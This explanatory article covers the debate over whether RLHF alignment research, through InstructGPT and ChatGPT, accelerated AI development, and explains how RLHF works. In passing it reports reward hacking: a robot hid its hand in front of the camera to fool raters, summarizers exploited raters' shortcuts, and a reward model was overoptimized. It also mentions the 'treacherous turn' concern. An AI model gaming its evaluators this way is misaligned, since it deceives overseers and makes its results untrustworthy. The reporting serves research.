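# Did alignment research speed up AI? The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

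## The claim and the people who dispute it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the system learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Much of the early work came from researchers at the AI company OpenAI who worried that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and saw RLHF as a first step toward controlling it. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. ChatGPT grew faster than any consumer application before it, and investment and competition in AI increased sharply. People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI have argued ever since about whether their own field brought it closer.

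A language model starts out as a *base model*, which its developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If asked for a recipe, it may write one, but it may also write a second request for a recipe or the comments under a recipe, since all of these follow such requests somewhere on the internet. *Fine-tuning* is further training, on far less data, that changes how the model responds. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. RLHF is another kind of fine-tuning and usually comes after the supervised kind. Some researchers use "RLHF" broadly for any training on outputs that people have rated highly. This dispute mostly concerns the narrower sense, in which one model learns to predict people's preferences and the language model is trained by reinforcement learning to produce outputs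 that the predictor scores highly.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and *capabilities* are what the system is able to do. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot. Suppose a base model has learned enough chemistry to pass an exam but rambles when asked an exam question, and fine-tuning then makes it answer. Its capabilities have changed little if the word means what the model could do at its best, but a great deal if it means what a customer can get out of it. People arguing over RLHF use both meanings, often without saying which.

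The dispute also involves *timelines*, meaning estimates of how long it will take to build AI powerful enough to transform or endanger the world. The more worried researchers consider a shorter timeline harmful in itself, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than its makers will do what they intend. If the research needed to find out has steps that must follow one another, hiring more people later cannot fully make up for years lost now. Laws and treaties are hard to hurry too. Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that for anyone who thinks unaligned AI of general human ability has more than a ten percent chance of leading to catastrophe, speeding up public progress toward it is "obviously bad". Conjecture allowed for exceptions but wanted far stronger evidence for them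 than people usually offer. It rejected the argument that others would do the same work anyway. It also rejected the argument that it is better to gradually close the *overhang*, the gap between what existing systems could already do and what anyone has got them to do, than to let it close in one jump. Defenders of RLHF rely on versions of both arguments.

Even people who worry about AI risk can think that losing a week of preparation time matters less at some stages than at others. Paul Christiano, whom TIME called one of the "principal architects" of RLHF, expects most useful safety work to happen late, when researchers can study how nearly dangerous systems fail. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that waking the public up to AI a week earlier did little harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. People who don't share the worry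 at all are more likely to see speeding up AI as a reason to praise RLHF.

### The accusation, link by link

Put in full, the accusation is a chain of six claims:

1. Researchers who wanted to make advanced AI safe developed RLHF.
2. RLHF turned language models from predictors of text into assistants that ordinary people could use.
3. ChatGPT succeeded because of that change.
4. Its success drew money into AI and pushed rivals to build competing systems.
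5. Dangerous AI will therefore arrive sooner.
6. Without the safety researchers' work, none of this would have happened as soon.

Someone could doubt any one of these and accept the rest. Robotics researchers were already trying to get machines to learn goals from people before OpenAI did, so the safety researchers may deserve only part of the credit or blame. Supervised fine-tuning alone might have made a good enough assistant. ChatGPT might have succeeded because it was free and easy to use. Investment in AI was already rising before the release. Money spent on chatbots may do little to bring dangerous systems closer. And a company with purely commercial motives might have developed RLHF a year or two later.

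The claims are also matters of degree. If, to use invented figures, RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT for a tenth of the following year's growth in AI investment, then RLHF accounted for a twentieth of that growth. Its share would be smaller if another laboratory would soon have had the method working. Moderate doubts about several claims multiply in this way into serious doubt about the total effect.

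Such sums can mislead because the accusation depends on the research's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Counterfactual effects don't have to add up to a hundred percent. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. The entire company is therefore a counterfactual effect of each founder. RLHF could likewise have been indispensable to ChatGPT even if several other things were too.

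Even if every claim in the chain is true, whether the researchers made a mistake depends on what alignment research gained in return.

### From 2017 to January 2023

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, where he and his colleagues showed that human feedback could be used to train simulated robots and game-playing programs toward goals that nobody had written down. Geoffrey Irving joined in the middle of that year and in 2018 started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, while others at OpenAI were building GPT-2, one of the company's early large language models. Christiano recalls that after a follow-up project, the method looked ready for use in products. GPT-3, a much larger base model, came out in 2020.

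At the start of 2021 Christiano left OpenAI to return to theoretical research. Around the same time several of his collaborators left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF to follow instructions, in January 2022, and released ChatGPT on 30 November. On 25 January 2023 Christiano defended the research in a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of catastrophic AI risk.

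The first version of his post did not mention ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, brought it up in the comments, and the exchange that followed is still the fullest statement of the two main positions.

### Three positions

Habryka holds that the acceleration was large and that the researchers could have avoided it. He wrote that he was "very confused" by Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue, since in his view RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That overstates RLHF's role, because ChatGPT also ran on a better underlying model, GPT-3.5. By his account, Habryka had already spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered Christiano and others answering that if the obstacle were that important, people who cared more about capabilities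 would already be working on it, though he allowed that he might be misremembering the details.

On whether the researchers could have avoided it, Habryka pointed out that in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as far as he knew, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

"Large" could mislead here, since both men ended up counting the time lost in weeks. Habryka thought weeks mattered, and he was at least as troubled by the number of companies now in the race, especially Google and Microsoft. He expected them to be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead and to make AI harder to regulate.

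Christiano holds that the effect was small and that most of it would have happened anyway. He thinks imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF, so a ChatGPT trained on well-written dialogues would have drawn about as much attention. In his view, ChatGPT had its impact because the public had badly underestimated language models and it gave them one that anybody could use. That misperception would have ended soon anyway, probably with the release of GPT-4. He grants that RLHF becomes more valuable as models improve, but argues that this also makes it more certain that somebody will build it. He adds the overhang argument, that slower progress now would mean faster and more abrupt progress later, which he estimates would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

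One could object that if RLHF was "inevitable", working on it brought little benefit as well as little harm, since others would soon have done the same work. He answers that timing matters for both. In his view, RLHF was going to happen sooner or later, and doing it early let alignment researchers start on whatever had to come next. He also does not treat RLHF research as good by definition, and asks for an argument that a given project addresses a real failure of alignment.

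Christiano himself identified a difference of outlook behind the particular disagreements. He tends to think that "fundamentals matter more" in the history of a technology, while Habryka sees more contingency and chance. Someone with Christiano's outlook will see ChatGPT as a product that was likely to appear around then anyway, while someone with Habryka's will see it as the result of choices that a handful of people at one company could have made differently. One product launch is poor evidence for either outlook, and the two men read the same events so differently partly because they already held different views of how technology develops.

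A third group is less troubled by the spillover from alignment research into capabilities, and wants more of the right kind. Its argument builds on the *alignment tax*, which is what developers give up by making a system aligned instead of building an unaligned one. Researchers had usually assumed that this tax ranged from zero, where developers give up nothing, to a level at which an aligned system is useless. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, proposed in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that it could fall below zero, so that the aligned system is also more capable. RLHF was its leading example. Companies with little interest in catastrophic risk adopted the method because their products needed it, and their models became less toxic and less dangerous as a result. The group argues that, because commercial pressure toward more powerful AI will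 continue, the best safety technique is one that companies have a strong commercial reason to use.

This argument is about what to want, and it is compatible with nearly every link in the chain. Its proponents don't welcome all progress in capabilities; AE Studio warned against pressing ahead while techniques of this sort are so few and so weak. The argument also depends on a broad meaning of "capabilities", by which GPT-4 is more capable than its base model because it is more useful. One commenter objected that RLHF improves whatever the raters choose to reward. If they were told to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, the product might get even better, in which case the part of the training that makes a model safer also makes the product worse. Another pointed out that an alignment technique can make today's products more useful without making safe advanced AI any easier to build than the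 dangerous kind. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proponents with a narrower claim than the phrase "negative tax" suggests, namely that safety features bundled with something customers want will spread and others may not.

The general attitude is common. AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers working on grants, and about 70 percent disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. But tolerating a side effect is a weaker position than welcoming it, and people who do this research for a living have reason to be tolerant. Adam Gleave (2025), who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, went further in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. Gleave argued that safety researchers must produce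 techniques good enough to give a company an edge, because leading developers are now spread over several countries and "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

### The same example in 2026

More than three years after the exchange on LessWrong, RLHF is still the case people usually cite. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, made it the main example in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to push AI forward. He extends the charge from OpenAI to DeepMind and Anthropic, writing that at all three, people working under the name of alignment first built larger language models and then added RLHF. He thinks a far-sighted person who wanted only to speed up AI would have done little differently in OpenAI's series of RLHF papers. On ChatGPT, he sides with Habryka and calls Christiano's arguments "very suspect".

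Ngo objects that people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities did something close to the opposite, and explained it to themselves with counterfactuals that nobody could check. He is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, which he considers too large a question to judge reliably. His objection shifts the dispute from how many weeks were lost to whether anyone should trust the people making those estimates.

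Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI on work people cannot easily check, replied that progress on alignment is more or less bound to help companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He agreed that many of Ngo's cases looked right, but he wanted a proper accounting of the benefits before calling the work a mistake. The question also mattered to him personally, because he thought he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he was working on. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes Ngo's list of present-day strategies that he considers likely to repeat the error, which includes trying to build AI systems that do alignment research.

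## How RLHF works and why alignment researchers developed it

RLHF trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down. Ordinary *reinforcement learning* needs a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Video games come with a score that can serve this purpose, but most things people want done do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition will often produce a robot that scores highly but scrambles the egg badly. A system can also learn by imitating people, but only on tasks they can demonstrate, and nobody can demonstrate how to move a many-jointed body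 that is nothing like their own.

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to score every attempt would cost far too much. With RLHF, people judge only a small sample, and a model that predicts their preferences, called the *reward model*, scores the rest.

### From a comparison to a score

Researchers ask people to compare answers to the same prompt because people compare answers more consistently than they score them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried scores from one to ten, but two good raters often used the scale differently, and the scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

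The reward model takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. The number means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from an assumption about how scores relate to choices, namely that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

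Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. Since $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.2}$ about 1.22, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

The reward model learns by making such predictions and comparing them with what people chose. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is

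$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the answer that scored 1.2, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If they chose the other one, it is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, and the surprising choice pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard as the expected one. The formula assumes that people almost never get an easy comparison wrong. Real raters sometimes do, so Christiano and colleagues altered it to allow a ten percent chance that the person had answered at random.

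Researchers then use the reward model to train the language model itself, which they call the *policy*. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the work on language models used an algorithm called PPO. This stage saves human labour because it needs no further human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training attempts with at most 60,000 human labels.

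But the reward model is a reliable guide only to answers like the ones people compared. A policy that does nothing but chase its score will eventually find strange outputs that it overrates. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. If training has made the answer that scores 1.2 twenty times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues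 used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.3 and the answer's final reward is 0.9.

Ziegler and colleagues also gave the formula for the policy that would do best under this penalised reward. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give two answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

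In this idealised form, RLHF only changes how often a model gives answers it could already have given. That fits the argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the method makes AI systems more useful without adding the kind of capabilities that make them dangerous. But it supports that argument less than it seems to, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, and training can increase that probability enormously.

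### Backflips and video games

The 2017 experiments used video clips instead of written answers. While a simulated robot or game-playing program practised, people compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model kept updating on their choices. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a score, which they hid from the system. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The games were harder, and although the programs had improved a good deal at most of them after 5,500 comparisons, the one playing Q\*bert never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the program trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress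 toward overtaking another car, while the score rewarded only success.

The team then turned to goals with no existing score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Dario Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), that they had spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a clumsier flip.

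The cost of training may be the most important result for the dispute over RLHF. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a system to play an Atari game took about $36 of human labour, at the American minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. They concluded that reducing the feedback further would save little.

In one failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the raters as if it had succeeded. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help the raters judge depth. In another, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

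Researchers outside AI safety had been training machines on people's feedback since at least 2009. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014, and that their own contribution was to extend it to deep neural networks and much harder tasks. The drift penalty in the later language work came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on generating music and dialogue.

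### A first step toward amplification and debate

Christiano says he pursued the project because of views he held in 2015 and still holds. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions. One alternative he had in mind was trying to write down human values formally.

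He also expected the simple version to run into difficulties, perhaps fatal ones. People may be unable to predict an action's consequences. A system might also behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophic too quickly for anyone to correct, which researchers call a *treacherous turn*.

Christiano was most interested in fixing these problems. In *iterated amplification*, a person tackles a hard question with the help of AI assistants that each take on part of it, and a new assistant learns from the combined result. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge will notice flaws in an argument when an opponent points them out. Both schemes still have the AI learn from human judgement, which is expensive.

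Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for mundane reasons. They therefore took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He wanted RLHF to make work on the deeper problems possible and to give people a reason to do it. At first he considered using an algorithm instead of human raters, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from an affordable amount of feedback. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

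Persuasion was therefore part of the project's purpose from early on. This makes it harder to defend the project as research that happened to have commercial uses, because a demonstration that convinces alignment researchers a method is practical will also convince others. It also makes the safety motive more believable, because someone who only wanted better products had no need to choose a method for its role in a later debate scheme.

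In an interview with Daniel Filan after leaving OpenAI, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that allows for the chance that things go well. He feared a society that had handed nearly all important thinking to machines, as though every person had ten bad employees, and then found that it had nobody else to give the work to.

The documents from 2017 support this justification, which deserves some caution because it was written later, in answer to critics. The paper linked the difficulty of specifying goals to concerns about misaligned AI, and OpenAI's announcement presented the method as a step towards safe systems and invited readers to apply to its safety team. Both also argued that the method would be useful. The paper's first paragraph said that learning hard-to-specify goals would greatly expand the possible impact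 of reinforcement learning. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on the project with OpenAI, emphasised that people without expertise could teach such systems with little feedback.

### From backflips to summaries

Christiano wanted to move on to language quickly, and planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He says that both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, tried the method on an older type of language model called an LSTM, but the results were not promising enough to scale up. Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study both. The team had to build much of the infrastructure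 for training large language models.

Ziegler and colleagues published the result in September 2019. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and asked people to choose the best of four outputs. For two style tasks, continuing a book passage cheerfully or with vivid physical description, 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

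The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters far preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even more. Their instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to spot, so some raters probably used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The researchers did not want the model to copy, but it learned to do so because raters rewarded it.

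In a more alarming case, a programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but training pushed it toward whatever people disliked most. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text severely, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

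OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* gave the motive for the work as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". The paper by Ziegler and colleagues was more explicit about capability, concluding that this kind of training was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, these alignment researchers singled out dialogue as a task their method would suit, more than three years before ChatGPT. They wrote that the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the person taking part, and that a model that has only learned to imitate is likely to go astray as the conversation gets longer. On safety, they wrote that amplification and debate need people and machines to communicate in ordinary language.

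After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which returned to summaries. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team mainly changed how it collected human feedback. It gathered comparisons in large batches so that it could check quality between rounds of training. It also gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

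The team used almost 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the original posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65 percent of the time. The RLHF models also summarized news articles well, with no extra training on news.

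Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the reward model. They trained a series of policies to maximize an early reward model's score, each with a smaller penalty for drift. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while their scores kept rising, until the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least. Some people feared that a powerful AI system would exploit the flaws in its instructions, and this was a small, measurable version of that problem.

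The comparison with imitation was uneven. The RLHF models had benefited from thousands of hours of raters' work, while the imitation models had learned from summaries that ordinary Reddit users wrote for their own posts. A fairer test would have used a model that imitated excellent summaries by people who had put in just as many hours, but Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford it. The paper therefore neither supports nor refutes Christiano's later claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

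The paper's section on broader impacts discusses the risks of toxic text, job losses to automation and models that manipulate people. It does not address whether the work might speed up AI development or set off a race.

### Handing the method to a product team

In 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an *API*, a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Since GPT-3 was a base model, customers who wanted a summary might show it several articles with summaries, then a new article, and let it continue the pattern. Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, who both worked on InstructGPT, said that members of the alignment team thought almost immediately of applying their method to GPT-3. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview given after ChatGPT's release, Lowe said that Christiano wrote the document proposing the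 project.

In late 2020 Christiano advertised for engineers and researchers to join his team of seven. He wrote in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* that the model's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line", because customers would be much better served by a model that tried to help them than by one that tried to predict the next word on a web page. He presented this commercial value as an advantage for safety research, since the team's success would matter to the people deploying the systems. He also saw aligning GPT-3 as practice for building alignment into far more powerful AI later.

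The team spent about a fifth of its effort on the API. It spent three-fifths on training models to do tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarizing texts longer than the raters had time to read, and the remaining fifth on more conceptual work and experiments with debates between people. This division is good evidence that Christiano was sincere in calling RLHF a first step.

Two years later, he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Both statements can be true, because the advertisement was about a fault in GPT-3 and RLHF was only one possible way to fix it. But he had recruited people partly by saying that fixing the fault was worth money to OpenAI, so a critic could fairly ask why he expected success to speed up AI so little.

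One commenter on the advertisement doubted the commercial value, saying they would have paid for the best possible text predictor but not for one that OpenAI had distorted to fit its own idea of helpfulness. Christiano replied that only a minority of API customers wanted to predict what people write on the internet. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on catastrophic AI risk, who had called the summarization work "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". In the comments, Christiano added that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed" and that it had merely moved the hardest problems into the vaguest part of its plan.

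Some of Christiano's team had begun applying the summarization results to OpenAI's products. Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. When Christiano left OpenAI, Leike, who had joined from DeepMind, took over the original team.

### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what came of this work. They hired about 40 contractors, and took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. For the very first version, the contractors had to make up prompts themselves, since people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Training then had three stages:

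1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modelling.** For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting produced many comparisons for the reward model to learn from.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers and the usual penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first stage.

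Lowe explained in the Arize interview why the method includes both imitation and comparison. If a model writes terrible summaries, asking people which one they prefer helps little. A few good examples change its behaviour much faster, and rankings are better for fine adjustments afterwards. Ouyang called the reward model the critical piece of the method and said the imitation stage was useful but not strictly necessary.

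The team found that reinforcement learning on its own made the model worse at some standard language tests, and added a term to offset this. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the penalised reward described earlier, averaged over the model's answers, with the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the starting point. The second rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$ sets how much this second part counts.

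All of this cost much less than making GPT-3. For the largest model, the final supervised and reinforcement-learning runs together took less than two percent of the computing GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues found that people much preferred the results to GPT-3's output, and argued that OpenAI's customers would gain more from further alignment work on existing models than from larger ones.

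Ouyang and his co-authors also called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems, and valued what they learned from using it with real customers. They wanted a low alignment tax so that companies would adopt such methods. Ouyang later said in the interview that the alignment team wasn't necessarily trying to make models better, "although that does happen as a side effect sometimes". That undersells the paper, in which he and his co-authors gave the gain to customers as one reason to do more of this work.

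Contractors producing InstructGPT's training data were told to put helping the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations, although Ouyang and colleagues said these two qualities were what they really cared about. They left the question of when a model should refuse for later work, and acknowledged that InstructGPT would usually follow an instruction even if the result could do harm.

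OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method but somewhat different data. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The company mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogues. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022.

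## How much RLHF improved the models

Between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI trained a stronger base model, taught it to imitate good answers and then applied RLHF. Comparing ChatGPT with the original GPT-3 therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, someone replying to Habryka argued that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Measuring what RLHF added requires holding the base model fixed and comparing RLHF with the supervised fine-tuning that came before it.

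### What the raters preferred

The InstructGPT experiments come closest to doing this. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training, and asked contractors which answers they preferred.

The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When both models were full-size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent (±3) of the time. GPT-3 lost many of these comparisons because it did not treat the prompt as a request. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts and InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose that prompt to show the difference, but base models often respond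 this way.

A base model does better if its prompt contains examples of what the user wants. Two members of the team each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before every request, and the team used the text that earned GPT-3's responses the highest score from the reward model. Even with this text, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71 percent of the time.

The most important comparison for the dispute over RLHF is between InstructGPT and the supervised model of the same size, which had learned only to imitate the contractors' written answers. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of the time. If imitation worked nearly as well, as Christiano later claimed, InstructGPT's win rate would probably have been closer to 50 percent.

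But InstructGPT received more human help than the supervised model, since it was trained using the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the money for the rankings on more and better examples. The supervised model did benefit slightly from the rankings, though, because the researchers used the reward model to choose which version of it to keep.

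InstructGPT beat the supervised model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with the specially written prompt, although the supervised model did better than the prompted GPT-3 in the team's other comparisons. Win rates can rank methods, but they don't measure how much of the improvement came from each.

The contractors' preference for InstructGPT looks solid. A second group of contractors, who had not produced any of the training data, chose InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The results also barely changed when the researchers used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The contractors were responding to more than politeness. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

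### The alignment tax

People did not always prefer the more able model. On DROP, a test of reasoning about the contents of a paragraph, the smallest InstructGPT model scored 24 and the full-size GPT-3 scored 35. The contractors could still prefer the smaller model because customers seldom asked for this kind of task. About 57 percent of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and only about 18 percent asked the model to classify something or answer a question.

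RLHF also made the full-size model worse at some tests, an alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues had hoped to avoid. They reduced it by adding the term described earlier, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models given a few worked examples before each question.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF without the added term | InstructGPT |
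|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a paragraph) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF without the added term lowered the model's score by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Adding the term reversed most of the decline, and InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Part of the decline came from the supervised training that preceded RLHF. When the models were given no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 28 on DROP, the supervised model 16, and InstructGPT 15.

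Anthropic reported a more favorable result in April 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models got much worse. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly every test when the prompts included no worked examples, and did about as well as before when the prompts included them. The researchers called this improvement an "alignment bonus", and *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes the paper as evidence. The small models may have suffered partly because Anthropic had collected its human feedback on answers from the 52-billion-parameter models, which wrote quite differently.

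RLHF also made Anthropic's large models better at programming, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues described these gains as modest, and found that they could get slightly better results by giving the original model a couple of examples of good code before the task. This helps explain the other results. If RLHF helps on a test without worked examples but makes no difference on a test with them, it has probably taught the model much of what it would have learned from the examples.

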